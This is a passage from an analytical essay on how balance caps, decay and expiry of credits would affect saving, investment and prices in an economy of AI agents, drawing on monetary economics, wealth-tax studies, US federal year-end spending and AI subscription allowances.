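These thresholds are caps that agents set for themselves. An operator's cap above them would change nothing, and one slightly below them would remove only the credits that agents value least. But credits in this model can't buy anything outside the system. If agents could exchange them for dollars, they would have no reason to stop earning, and the operator's cap would matter much more.

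Adding scrip to the economy increases trade at first, because fewer agents have nothing to spend. But Kash and colleagues find that trade stops altogether once the average balance passes a critical level, because everyone has enough for the foreseeable future and nobody volunteers to earn more. The best amount of scrip is just below the amount that causes this collapse.

A similar problem arose in the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington who paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. Couples who wanted to save coupons went out less, which left fewer chances for anyone to earn them. The co-op tried setting how often members had to go out, but this failed. Issuing more coupons worked very well until there were so many that couples who wanted an evening out couldn't find a sitter. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that forced spending may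 not make up for a shortage of money.

An operator that caps balances can cause a similar stoppage by letting the average balance get close to the cap, B, because sellers then have no room for payments. The operator has to keep the average near the middle of the range, and giving credits to new members pushes it up.

Flexible prices would change both results. Kash and colleagues expect that if prices could move freely, too much scrip would cause inflation instead of a collapse. Halving every price would also double the number of purchases that a cap of B credits can cover, so in a market short of credits, falling prices could undo much of the damage from a cap. Prices could not adjust this way if the operator fixed the value of a credit in dollars or computing time, which it might want to do for other reasons.

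Pooling helps even when prices are fixed. Members of a group that shares its scrip can buy whenever the group has any left. Outsiders usually gain too, because the group's members work less often and leave more jobs for others. Loans could give everyone much of the same benefit, though Kash and colleagues warn that lending would need careful design to prevent abuse. In the simplest market above, letting balances fall to −10 under a cap of 9 would cut the loss from 19% to about 10%, if the operator kept the average balance in the middle of the new range.

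### What decay costs

Under decay, an agent can still hold as large a buffer as it likes, but it holds fewer credits because each one loses value over time. Economists have studied this problem for decades in the case of inflation, which erodes the value of cash in much the same way. Inflation of 10% a year is like decay of about 0.8% a month.

The traditional way to measure the loss is a "welfare triangle", which the economist Martin Bailey introduced in 1956. Craig and Rocheteau (2005), in *Rethinking the Welfare Cost of Inflation*, give an example in which people hold 200 units of money when holding it costs nothing and 100 when it costs 10% a year. The first unit they give up provides almost no convenience. The last provides convenience worth 10% of its face value a year, or they would have given it up sooner. If the value rises in a straight line from the first unit to the last, the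 lost convenience is half of 100 × 10%, or 5 units a year. This is the area of a triangle on a graph of the demand for money.

People also lose 10 units a year on the 100 they still hold. With decay, the operator can reissue those credits, so the economy as a whole loses only the triangle. Part of that loss is the effort people spend avoiding the charge. Milton Friedman gave the example of a shopkeeper who hires an errand boy to fetch change from the bank so the shop can keep less cash.

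*Inflation and Welfare* (Lucas, 2000) estimates from US data for 1900–94 that cutting inflation from 10% to zero would be worth slightly less than 1% of income. *A Unified Framework for Monetary Theory and Policy Analysis* (Lagos and Wright, 2005) puts the gain at 3% to 5% of consumption.

The gap exists mainly because the triangle measures only what money is worth to the person holding it, while sellers also gain when buyers have money. Craig and Rocheteau's example is a taxi ride worth $110 to the passenger that costs the taxi company $90 to provide. At a fare of $100, each side gains $10. If keeping $100 in cash for the ride costs the passenger $15, she won't do it, and they lose a trade worth $20. Lagos and Wright model this kind of bargaining.

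Craig and Rocheteau (2006) later found in *Inflation and Welfare* that the true cost is roughly the triangle estimate divided by the buyer's share of the gain. The two methods agree when buyers get the whole gain, at about 1.5% of income for 10% inflation, but the cost about doubles when buyers get half. Some of the disagreement is statistical. On the same century of US data, the triangle estimate alone ranges from just over 0.5% to just under 1.5%, depending on the curve they fit.

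In an agent economy, decay would therefore do more harm where sellers have more bargaining power. It could even help in a market with too many sellers by discouraging some from entering. Craig and Rocheteau find that, allowing for such effects, 10% inflation could cost anywhere from less than 1% to more than 5% of income.

### German money that lost value

By June 2006, 16 regions of Germany had their own currencies alongside the euro, nearly all designed to lose value. *Regional currencies in Germany* (Rösl, 2006), a paper published by the Bundesbank, the German central bank, calculated what decay would cost if it applied to all the country's cash and overnight bank deposits at 12% a year, the rate used by the Kann Was, a currency in the northern town of Bad Oldesloe.

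Holding ordinary money already cost about 5% a year in lost interest, so 12% decay would raise the cost to 17%. Rösl assumes that people would reduce their balances in proportion, to less than 30% of the original amount. He finds that the first percentage point of decay would do as much harm as losing 0.8% of consumption. Multiplying by 12 gives him 9.7% of consumption, or about €130 billion a year.

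That multiplication overstates the loss. As people hold less money, each further point of decay affects a smaller balance, and under Rösl's own formula the twelfth point costs only about 0.24% of consumption. Adding up the points gives about 5%, or €65 billion. Even this figure depends on his assumption about how much people would cut their balances, which he did not test.

Rösl put the loss from the actual regional currencies at only around €20,000 a year, with about €200,000 worth in circulation. People could use these currencies for a few local purchases and keep the rest of their money in euros. The large estimate applies only when there is no ordinary money to hold instead.

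### Agents that trade and convert quickly

Decay is costly for people largely because they spend slowly. Suppose an agent keeps an average buffer of 50 credits and makes 10,000 one-credit purchases a month. Decay of 5% a month costs it 2.5 credits, or 0.025% of its spending. A person with the same buffer who made ten one-credit purchases a month would lose 25%. Fast agents can therefore keep a buffer that covers many purchases, even at decay rates that would cost people a large share of their spending.

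Trading faster does less to relieve a cap. In the simplest market, a cap of 9 loses 19% of trades whether agents trade every second or every week. A fast agent may be able to try again almost at once, but Kash and colleagues note that many requests for information or computation lose most of their value if delayed.

Fast conversion is a bigger help, because an agent that can buy credits the moment it needs them hardly needs a buffer. Suppose it spends S credits a month, evenly, and each conversion from outside money costs it f credits in fees and effort. If it converts k times a month, its average balance is S/2k, and its total monthly cost is:

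fk + δS/2k

The best k lowers this cost to √(2fδS). For an agent that spends 10,000 credits a month at 5% decay, that is about 316 credits if each conversion takes staff time worth 100 credits, and about 3 credits if software does each conversion for 0.01 credits.

With open exchange, the loss estimates for human money are probably far too high for agents, because buyers could top up just before each purchase and sellers near the cap could convert their surplus into dollars. As with large projects, the losses return if the operator restricts exchange or requires a person to approve each conversion.

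### Trading without money

A buyer with no credits might offer goods or a promise to pay later. Imas and Krishnan tested how well AI agents do this in simulations with language models. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. The agents took one action per round and succeeded if they ended up with the good they wanted.

Under barter, small groups did well, but fewer than half of the trades succeeded once there were 8 to 12 agents. An agent had to find someone who both owned what it wanted and wanted what it owned. A central planner that could see everyone's goods and wants improved the results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs produced a few more trades, but the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why that would make sense.

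Imas and Krishnan then added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. A run with eight agents needed 23 messages to the exchange and 23 back.

These simulations had fixed prices and a frictionless exchange, and no agent faced a cap or decay. They compared a market that has money with one that has none, so they can't show how many trades a particular limit would prevent. They suggest that agents are poor at finding other ways to pay. Newer models may be better, but an operator shouldn't count on barter and IOUs to replace trades that a low cap prevents.

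## Saving and investing when balances shrink

A buffer protects an agent against running short in the next few days or weeks. Saving for something several months away, such as a large batch of computation due at the end of the year, costs more under decay because the balance shrinks the whole time. An agent might also invest by spending credits now on something that pays off later, such as a software tool, a dataset or a good reputation. A new agent can build its reputation by doing its first jobs below cost.

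People save for old age, for their children and for bad times, while an agent's patience comes from its principal's instructions or its training. If a principal judges its agent only on this month's results, the agent has little reason to save in any currency. For an agent that looks further ahead, the cost of waiting is easy to calculate. Its response is harder to predict, and the evidence comes from taxes on human households, economic models and a simulation of people.

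### When a credit is worth keeping

A credit kept for n months at a decay rate δ shrinks to (1 − δ)^n. If spending one credit is worth V₀ to the agent now and Vₙ in n months, saving pays when:

(1 − δ)^n × Vₙ > V₀

If balances decay by 5% a month, one credit shrinks to 0.54 credits in a year, so saving it for a year is worthwhile only if a credit spent then brings at least 1.85 times the value of a credit spent today. The table gives this multiple for other delays and rates.

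| Months until use | Decay of 1% a month | Decay of 5% a month | Decay of 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 1.85 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 3.42 | 12.54 |

These figures are for a perfectly patient agent. If an agent values a benefit 1% less for each month of delay, the multiple for a year at 5% monthly decay rises from 1.85 to 2.09.

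The table also assumes stable prices. If computing became 3% cheaper every month, a credit kept for a year at 5% monthly decay would buy 78% as much computing as it does today, rather than 54%.

Reissuing the removed credits in equal shares doesn't change the saving condition, because an agent gets its share whether it saved or spent, and each credit it keeps still shrinks by 5% a month. If the operator destroyed the removed credits instead, the number of credits would fall by 5% a month, and prices, if free to move, would eventually fall at about the same rate. Savers would have fewer credits, but each would buy more. Decay therefore discourages saving mainly when the operator replaces the credits it removes, or keeps prices steady by fixing the value of a credit in dollars or computing time.

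An expiring credit keeps its full value until its last day. An agent can save it without loss for purchases before then, but has no reason to save it for later ones.

### Saving less or saving more

Decay lowers the return on saving, so some agents will spend more now and save less. Economists call this the substitution effect. The income effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent that needs a certain amount later has to save more to make up for the decay.

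Suppose an agent has to pay 12,000 credits for a data licence at the end of the year. Without decay, it can save 1,000 a month. If balances decay by 5% a month, it needs to save about 1,305 a month, or 31% more. The agent will probably save the extra if it can't work without the data, but it may give up on the licence and save nothing if the data is merely useful.

Which effect is larger depends on how willing the saver is to shift spending over time, which is usually measured by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (e). This is the percentage change in the ratio of later to earlier spending when the return on saving changes by 1%. An agent with a low e prefers to use about the same amount of computing every year, while one with a high e will do most of its work in whichever year is cheapest.

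In the standard textbook model, an agent with credits to divide between this year and next, and no other income, saves this share of them:

R^(e − 1) / (1 + R^(e − 1))

Here R is what remains of a saved credit, or 0.54 after a year at 5% a month. The formula treats both years as equally important. With 1,000 credits, the agent would save:

| Elasticity (e) | No decay | Decay | Decay with equal reissue |
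|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 635 | 485 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 351 |
| 2 | 500 | 351 | 226 |

Without reissue, decay makes the first agent save more and the last save less. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out.

In the final column all agents are alike, and at the end of the year the operator gives each one the credits that the average agent lost. This offsets each agent's loss, which removes the income effect and leaves only the substitution effect, so every agent saves less than it would without decay. Reissuing credits makes decay fairer, but it also removes the main reason to save more in response. In a real market with unequal balances, agents with above-average savings would still lose more than they got back, so some income effect would remain for them.

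### What two wealth taxes did to saving

An annual wealth tax takes a fraction of what people own each year, much as decay does.

Denmark used to tax household wealth above a threshold that only about the richest 2% exceeded. Until the late 1980s the top rate was 2.2% a year, which would take half the return on an asset yielding 4.4%. Starting in 1989 the government cut the rate to 1% and doubled the threshold for married couples, and in 1997 it abolished the tax. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) used the 1989 reform to measure how such a tax affects people's wealth.

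They compared couples with single people because the higher threshold freed couples between roughly the 98th and 99th percentiles from the tax but did nothing for singles at the same level. They also compared people in the top 1% who had reached a ceiling on their total tax bill with equally rich people who had not. Those at the ceiling owed no extra tax on extra wealth, so the cut affected them differently. After eight years, the reform had raised taxable wealth by about 19% among the moderately wealthy couples and 31% among the very wealthy.

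A lower tax leaves people with more wealth even if they don't change their behaviour. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about a tenth of the effect for the couples and a fifth for the very wealthy. The rest may include people hiding less from the tax authority as well as saving more. Banks and other third parties reported most assets, which limited how much people could hide, but households reported some assets themselves. In a model that Jakobsen and colleagues fitted to these results, the effects grew to 30% for the couples and 65% for the very wealthy after 30 years.

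Evidence from Norway suggests the opposite. Its wealth tax was about 1% a year and applied to around 15% of taxpayers. In 2010 the tax authority began valuing homes with a formula that assigned price levels to geographic zones. Similar houses on opposite sides of a zone boundary could have very different taxable values, even where market prices barely changed. *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring, 2024) compared households near these boundaries, using only people who had lived in the same home since 2007, before the tax authority developed the formula.

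Households that had to pay more tax because of the formula saved more. Each extra krone of wealth tax raised their net financial saving by 3.76 kroner a year, after adjusting for the tax itself. They financed most of this by working longer, often by delaying retirement, and their after-tax earnings rose by 2.37 kroner for each krone of tax. The average age in the sample was about 61, so many households may have been preparing for tax bills they would have to pay out of a pension. Ring finds that the results fit an elasticity between 0.06 and 0.12, close to the first row of the table above.

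The two studies measure different things and cover different people. Danish tax records mix saving with tax avoidance, while Ring could follow financial saving through reports from banks and other institutions. Jakobsen and colleagues find that very rich people keep accumulating wealth until about 80 and die with most of it, so much of what they save is for heirs or has no planned use. People can cut back on that kind of saving more easily than on saving for retirement.

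The same distinction probably matters for agents. An agent saving for computation it needs resembles a Norwegian household near retirement, and may respond to decay by working more. It can do so only if it finds buyers, which gets harder if every agent tries at once. An agent that accumulates credits because its principal has no immediate use for them resembles the Danish rich, and would probably let its balance fall.

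Ring also separates two effects of the Norwegian tax on saving. A higher average tax rate makes people poorer, which led them to save more. A higher marginal rate reduces the reward for saving one more krone, which lowered saving by a smaller amount. Equal reissue would cancel the first effect for the average participant but leave the second. The Norwegian evidence therefore suggests that decay with equal reissue would reduce saving slightly, even though the tax as a whole increased it.

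Applying either study to a decay rate of 5% a month would be risky. That rate removes 46% of a balance in a year, about 20 times the top Danish rate. Wealth taxes also cover most of what a household owns, though not evenly. Norway counted an owner-occupied home at a quarter of its estimated market value but bank deposits in full, so a household could reduce its tax by putting savings into its home. It could also avoid the tax by moving abroad. Decay applies only to credits, so an agent can avoid it by buying almost anything else. Credit balances could therefore fall sharply even if agents saved as much as before but in other forms.

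### Tobin's case for more investment

If agents respond to decay by keeping fewer credits and buying more tools and data, the economy could become more productive. *Money and Economic Growth* (Tobin, 1965) explains why money might hold back investment. People will refuse an investment with a low return only if they can keep their savings somewhere else, and money gives them that alternative.

Making money less attractive should therefore push savings into productive assets. *Output, Growth, Welfare, and Inflation* (Haslag, 1997), a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes this effect when inflation rises permanently. People move from money into equipment and buildings until the economy reaches a higher level of output. Growth is faster during the transition, then returns to its old rate.

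Some of the extra investment would come from savers who previously found investing too much trouble. Haslag describes a model by Freeman and Huffman in which anyone can hold money, but buying productive assets requires a flat fee. Small savers hold money because the fee would consume their gains. When inflation rises, the fee becomes worth paying for some of them. Agents face similar fixed costs, such as the cost of testing a tool before relying on it, and decay would make more of them willing to pay.

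Decay can also encourage wasteful investment. Suppose an agent has 1,000 credits and no good use for them until next year. It could buy a dataset that will earn back only 700. Without decay, it would keep the credits. If they decayed at 5% a month, they would shrink to about 540 by then, so the agent would be 160 credits better off buying the dataset. But the economy would have put 1,000 credits' worth of work into something worth 700.

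Decay could also push large holders into stockpiling computing capacity, a more direct source of power than credits.

### Stockman's case for less

Tobin's argument works best when a saver can buy a productive asset immediately. If the saver has to build up money first, decay makes investing more expensive. *Anticipated inflation and the capital stock in a cash in-advance economy* (Stockman, 1981) models an economy in which higher inflation reduces productive capital in the long run. Haslag explains that Stockman started from the fact that firms often have to put up some cash for an investment project, or keep money on deposit to get a bank loan.

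Whether inflation reduces capital depends on which purchases require money. Abel (1985), in *Dynamic Behavior of Capital Accumulation in a Cash-in-Advance Model*, restates Stockman's model with two versions of the rule that buyers must hold money before they spend it. If the rule covers only consumption, inflation doesn't change the long-run amount of capital. If it also covers investment, capital falls, because the return required on the last unit of capital rises by the same percentage as the money supply grows each period. For example, if investors required a 10% return when the money supply was constant, they would require 10.5% when it grew by 5% a period.

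That increase is small because investors in the model hold money for only one period. An agent saving for a large tool may hold credits for much longer. At 5% monthly decay, an agent that sets credits aside six months before a purchase must set aside 36% more than the price. If it instead saves in six equal monthly amounts and buys as soon as it sets aside the last, it pays only about 13% extra, because the credits are held for less time on average. Saving this way for a year adds 31%, as calculated for the data licence. A tool that returns 20% more than its price is therefore worth saving for if that takes six months, but not if it takes a year.

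Decay can also weaken the reason to earn. Haslag describes models in which inflation erodes wages before people can spend them, so people work less. Equipment produces less because fewer people are using it, and investment also falls. Agents don't take time off, but their principals could use the same computing capacity for something that pays in dollars.

The evidence from national economies is inconclusive. Haslag reports that early studies found slower growth in countries with higher inflation, but that the relationship often disappeared when researchers controlled for other differences between countries. The formal studies he surveys found no significant positive relationship between inflation and growth. That is some evidence against a large Tobin effect, although inflation also causes problems, such as distorted taxes, that a fixed rate of decay might avoid.

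Haslag also points out that a permanent rise in inflation from zero makes people worse off in all the main models he reviews, including those where output rises. An operator therefore shouldn't judge decay by investment alone.

### A model in which mild decay helps

In *"Gesell" Tax and Efficiency of Monetary Exchange*, Menner (2011) reaches a more favourable result for low rates of decay. The tax is named after Silvio Gesell, who argued in the early twentieth century that money should lose value like the goods it buys.

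In Menner's model, buyers must put effort into searching for sellers. A buyer who searches harder also helps sellers by making a sale more likely, but buyers ignore this benefit and search too little. A tax on money makes them search harder, because any money they don't spend will shrink. Sellers then hold fewer unsold goods, so less deteriorates in storage.

People in Menner's model need money to buy investment goods as well as consumption goods. This requirement reduces capital in Stockman's model, but here faster trade more than offsets that effect at moderate tax rates. Menner tested taxes from zero to 9% a year, along with inflation of up to about 7%. Output, capital, investment and consumption were all highest at intermediate rates. With stable prices, the best tax was about 5% a year, close to the 5.2% that Gesell had proposed. With some inflation, which also encourages people to spend,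 the best tax was lower. Very high taxes or inflation did harm.

A tax of 5% a year is about 0.43% a month. At that rate, saving is worthwhile if using the balance in a year is worth at least 1.05 times as much as using it today, so the tax discourages saving only a little. The highest tax Menner tested is less than 0.8% a month, so his model gives no support for decay of 5% a month.

The welfare estimate is also less secure than the output estimate. Menner assumes that people value government spending substantially. When he assumes they value it little or not at all, welfare keeps rising with the tax across the whole range, which he considers implausible.

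It's also unclear whether agents have the problem that the tax solves. A program can check a directory of sellers in seconds, and in Imas and Krishnan's simulations every agent found what it wanted once there was money and a common exchange. If searching takes almost no effort, agents will already do enough of it. But judging a seller's work can be harder than finding the seller. An agent may have to pay for trial runs to learn whether the work is any good, and Menner's argument could apply to that expense.

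### What decides whether agents invest more

The size of the purchase relative to income probably matters most. An agent that can buy a tool from this month's earnings doesn't need to hold savings that shrink, so Tobin's effect should dominate. Stockman's effect becomes stronger when a tool costs several months' income, and if the price is above the ceiling s/δ, the agent can never save enough. Most agent payments today are for less than a dollar, so decay would seldom delay a purchase. It would matter more for the large research projects that Tomašev and colleagues hope to see, where loans and staged payments would help.

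The asset also has to keep its value better than a credit. Some datasets go out of date quickly, and a new model can make a specialised tool unnecessary. A tool that loses 5% of its usefulness each month stores value no better than a credit that decays at the same rate, though it may still earn something while it lasts. Reputation could be a better investment if buyers remember good work for years. It is less useful to an agent that will soon be replaced, unless the replacement can inherit the record.

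Exchange with the outside economy weakens both effects. If agents can convert credits into dollars whenever they like, they will mostly convert their idle credits. They will then compare the return on a tool with the return on a bank account rather than on a shrinking balance, so there is little of the extra investment Tobin expected. Agents saving for a large purchase can also hold their savings in dollars, which avoids Stockman's extra cost.

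The effect of decay may also depend on how fast new money is created. *On 'Rusting' Money* (Rehme, 2024) models an economy in which people value owning productive capital for its own sake. In its model, introducing decay alone lowers long-run capital, consumption and wages. But once some decay is in place, creating new money faster raises capital, and a large enough increase can outweigh the harm from the decay.

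This result depends on the decay charge using up goods that people could otherwise consume or invest. In Rehme's long-run equations, output equals consumption plus the charge. Without that term, long-run capital in his model no longer depends on decay or money creation. An operator that deducts credits by software and gives them to other participants uses up almost nothing. In an agent economy, decay may therefore not cause the harm Rehme finds, and combining it with new money may not bring the benefit he finds.

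### A basic income that decays

An operator could limit decay to the credits it hands out and let agents keep their earnings in an ordinary currency. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (Yamada, 2026) simulates a similar arrangement for people. Everyone receives a basic income in a currency that loses value. Wages come in a standard currency, the only one people can save. They cannot convert the decaying currency into the standard one.

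The most important setting is the acceptance ratio, the share of necessities that people can buy with the decaying currency. They have to buy the rest, such as housing or medical care, with standard money. At each step a person chooses essential work, non-essential work or no work. Essential work is the most burdensome, and people differ in how much they mind working. They pick the option with the best combination of necessities, leftover standard money and effort, with a penalty if they can't cover their necessities.

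Nearly everyone did essential work throughout when the acceptance ratio was below a certain threshold, but essential work dropped suddenly above it. The drop depended on whether people still needed wages to pay for necessities, and the size of the basic income hardly affected where it happened. At higher acceptance ratios, the average share of people not working rose, and many people stopped working at once for brief periods, even though they could still meet their needs.

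Yamada interprets the higher average as people delaying work and therefore building fewer skills. The simulation doesn't model skills, so it can't show that any were lost. Nobody in it learns from working or earns more with experience, and a person who stops working can return at the same wage. The loss of skills is a plausible guess about what would happen if people worked less.

The claim that work declines while essential services remain stable has a further problem. Yamada measures essential work as a fraction of all the simulated people. Where that fraction stays close to 100%, hardly anyone can be out of work, so any large rise in non-work must happen at higher acceptance ratios.

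We also can't tell from the simulation how much of the effect comes from decay. Yamada lists the decay rate among the settings he explored but reports no results for different rates, and he doesn't compare the system with a basic income that keeps its value. Such an income could also reduce work if it covered most of people's needs.

In an agent economy, the closest equivalent of the acceptance ratio is the share of its running costs that an agent can pay with the operator's credits. If a monthly allowance covers nearly all of its model calls, the agent has less need to find customers and might be slow to build a reputation, which it can do only by completing jobs. Lost skills are less of a concern, since an agent's abilities come largely from its model, which its principal can upgrade at any time.

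### How a cap changes saving

A cap doesn't shrink a balance, so it doesn't affect saving below B. An agent with less than B should save a credit whenever its later use is worth more than its present one. Once the agent's balance reaches B, it can't save another credit, however valuable the later use would be.

A cap therefore amounts to a 100% tax on everything above B. The wealth taxes in Denmark and Norway also applied only above a threshold, and both studies found very few people keeping their wealth just below it. Avoiding a tax of 1% or 2% a year wasn't worth the trouble. Under a cap, successful agents couldn't go above the threshold, so many would end up with balances at B.

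A cap can affect an agent's saving before its balance reaches the limit. If balances are capped at 20,000 credits, an agent that would have to save alone for a 30,000-credit tool has no reason to start. An agent saving for a 10,000-credit tool can ignore the cap.

Agents near the cap will also spend in a hurry. Suppose the cap is 20,000 credits, and an agent holding 15,000 is about to receive 10,000. It has to spend 5,000 first or lose that much of the payment, so even a tool that will earn back only half its price is worth buying. Decay can cause the same wasteful investment, but a cap affects only agents near it, and the pressure on them is much stronger. If such an agent has nothing useful to buy, it may turn down work instead and miss the chance to add to its reputation.

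## How forced spending distorts prices

An agent that hurries to spend its balance affects everyone else in the market, because its bids help to set the prices they pay.

In an ordinary market, a buyer pays 5 credits for something only if it expects no better use for them, now or later. Prices therefore partly reflect how much buyers need things. A credit about to expire has no alternative use, so its holder gains from any purchase worth more than nothing. An agent with 100 credits that expire at midnight will pay all 100 for a dataset that saves its principal ten cents. When many agents are in this position, prices mostly reflect how many credits had to be spent that day.

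Agents can spend expiring credits only if sellers will accept them. If a credit keeps its original expiry date when it changes hands, a seller who receives it an hour before expiry has only that hour to spend it, and will probably refuse it or charge more. Older credits would then buy less than newer ones, and sellers would have to quote different prices for different expiry dates. Forced spending is most likely when the operator is the seller and cancels the credits it receives, or when spending a credit resets its expiry date.

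### Two agents and 100 hours of computing

Suppose two agents each receive 100 credits a week and bid for 100 hours of computing. The operator divides the hours in proportion to the bids, so the price of an hour is the total credits bid divided by 100. Each week, an hour is worth $10 to one agent and $1 to the other, and the two values swap the following week.

If credits expire after a week, both agents always bid all their credits. The price is 2 credits an hour, and each agent gets 50 hours. One agent gets $500 of value from its hours and the other gets $50, for a total of $550 a week.

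If credits don't expire, each agent can save its allowance in its bad week and bid 200 credits in its good one. From the second week on, one agent bids 200 and the other bids nothing, so all 100 hours go to the agent that values them at $10 each, for a total of $1,000 a week. Expiry wastes 45% of that value, but nobody could tell from the price, which is 2 credits an hour either way.

A credit life of two weeks is enough to achieve this, because neither agent has to wait longer than that for a good week. But a balance cap of 100 credits would do as much damage as weekly expiry, because an agent that saved one allowance would have no room for the next.

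The example assumes that agents take the price as given, as they would if each represented a large group of similar agents. With only two bidders, an agent that knew the other would not bid could buy all 100 hours for one credit.

Forced spending distorts the price when agents' needs rise and fall together. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to both agents in a busy week and $1 to both in a quiet one. If credits expire weekly, the price is 2 credits in both weeks. If credits last, the agents save in the quiet week until a credit buys the same value in either week. This happens when the busy-week price is ten times the quiet-week price, at about 3.64 and 0.36 credits.

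The two agents get the same total value under both rules because they use all the hours every week. But sellers need the difference in price between busy and quiet weeks. Suppose a small firm that supplies a few of these hours must shut down for one hour of maintenance. With expiring credits, it loses about 2 credits whichever week it chooses. With lasting credits, it loses ten times as much in the busy week as in the quiet one, so it will choose the quiet week, and its customers will lose $1 of value instead of $10. A firm deciding whether to add capacity for busy periods needs the same price difference.

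### Decay stops only the small postponements

Now suppose that credits decay instead of expiring. If the price is the same in both periods, the earlier saving condition means that decay stops only postponements whose gain per period is below:

1/(1 − δ) − 1

If balances decay by 5% a week, waiting a week makes sense only if it raises the value of an hour by more than 5.3%. In the two-agent market, waiting makes an hour ten times as valuable, so the agents would keep waiting at any decay rate below 90% a week. At 5%, the saver has 195 credits in its good week instead of 200, and the price drops to 1.95 credits an hour. The hours still go where they are worth $10, and their total value is still $1,000.

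When decay stops an agent from waiting, the loss is small. If an hour were worth $10 in the good week and $9.80 in the bad one, waiting would gain only 2%, so at 5% decay both agents would spend at once and split the hours, for a total value of $990. The loss is largest when the gain from waiting is just under the threshold. Half the hours then go to an agent that values them at 1 − δ times the other agent's value, and the market loses a fraction δ/2 of its value.

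| Decay per period | Smallest gain worth waiting one period for | Largest loss in the two-agent market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 100% (expiry) | No gain is large enough | 50% |

Mild decay therefore does little harm when needs swing widely from one period to the next, but it does more when the swings are slow. With decay of 5% a month and a wait of 12 months, the threshold is 85% and the largest loss is 23%.

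Decay also makes prices slightly less responsive to changes in agents' needs. In the market where both agents are busy at the same time, 5% decay makes the busy price 9.5 times the quiet price, rather than ten times. A swing in needs of less than 5.3% would not show up in prices. But if balances expire after one period, prices don't reflect swings of any size. An operator that wants agents to hold less would therefore usually do better to tax savings, as some experimental computing markets did, than to cancel them.

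These results come from arithmetic and assume that agents know when their good week is coming. An agent that is unsure has less reason to wait under any rule, but more reason to keep a reserve.

### Year-end spending by US federal agencies

The best evidence on how organisations behave when money is about to expire comes from government. Much of a US federal agency's budget lapses if the agency has not committed it by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal spending on outside contracts in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. Nearly 9% of the year's contract spending fell in that week, compared with about 2% if agencies had spread it evenly.

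A year-end surge in spending alone doesn't prove waste. An agency can't know in January what it will need in August, so it sensibly keeps some money back, and if no emergency comes, it still has that money in September. Whether the money is wasted depends on what the agency then buys. Liebman and Mahoney could check this for information technology, where projects had quality ratings, and found that projects bought at the end of the year were rated substantially lower.

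The Department of Justice had special authority to carry unused funds over to later IT projects, and its IT spending rose only a little at the end of the year. This fits the theory, but it is only one department, and it may have differed from the others in other ways. It also bought too few large projects late in the year to show much about their quality.

The study measured the quality of purchases rather than their prices, so it supports the first step of the argument, that holders of expiring money accept worse purchases, better than the second, that prices become less informative. Some of the fall in quality may also come from overworked officials writing contracts in a hurry. Agents would be less prone to this, but people who had to approve their purchases might still rush.

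Federal agencies have another reason to spend everything. They fear that the legislature will cut next year's budget if they return money. Carry-over alone doesn't remove that fear. An agent economy would have the same problem only if the operator, or the agent's principal, based each allowance on how much of the last one the agent had used.

### AI allowances that reset

Many people who use AI already have an allowance that expires. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined the pricing pages of companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms. Of the 29 products with public prices, 16 were subscriptions with a usage quota. Another 23 had no public prices. The video generator HeyGen lets customers carry over unused quota, but the image generator Midjourney does not let them carry over unused fast computing time.

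The large chatbots have stricter terms. *Transferability of Token Usage Rights* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the paid plans for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Unused allowances lapsed at the end of the period, and subscribers could not move them to another account or service. Promotional credit can expire too. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude subscribers credit that lapsed 90 days after they claimed it.

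There seems to be no sound evidence on whether these deadlines cause a rush of low-value use. Gupta recorded prices and rules but not what customers did. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not empirically analyzed the problems that fixed allowances cause.

One anecdote comes from IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*, which quotes a user who feels "nervous" when some of a Claude or Codex subscription is left over, because they haven't got the most out of it. Imbue's *Use your unused Claude tokens for good* (2026) describes a more systematic response. The software company published a script that checks a subscriber's Claude quota every ten minutes and starts an agent if the subscriber has used less than 80% of the current five-hour allowance and is below a set pace for the week. One Imbue engineer used this spare quota to find and fix bad software tests, and in a day the agents produced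 nine batches of code that the team accepted.

A deadline prompted this spending, but it went to useful work that the engineer had considered a lower priority. Imbue also says that 40% of a typical day's five-hour quota expires unused, but doesn't explain how it got the figure. If that is roughly right, most people don't rush to use what is left. Spending the remainder takes a person some effort, though, while a script can do it automatically, so agents would probably let less of their quota expire and take on more low-value work.

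Minimum-use targets and rankings caused the better-known cases of wasted AI use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Salesforce flagged anyone who used less than $170 of tokens a month, so developers asked models to build things they would never release. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies measure use.) At Meta, according to SemiAnalysis, employees had agents do research for hours to climb a ranking of the heaviest users. Targets and rankings would encourage this even if every unused token carried over, but both cases show that usage figures stop reflecting need once people have another reason to spend.

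Company AI budgets are currently a poor place to look for a year-end spending rush because many run out early. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, according to Fortune (2026). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). If unused money lapses, such a limit could cause a small rush at the end of every month, but there appear to be no public figures on whether it does.

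AI companies could easily test whether deadlines make people use more of their allowance. Claude's five-hour allowance starts with a subscriber's first request, so different people's allowances expire at different times. Anthropic could compare subscribers whose allowance is about to expire with others who, at the same hour, have most of their window left. If deadlines matter, the first group should send more requests, and a larger share of them should be for work that could have waited.

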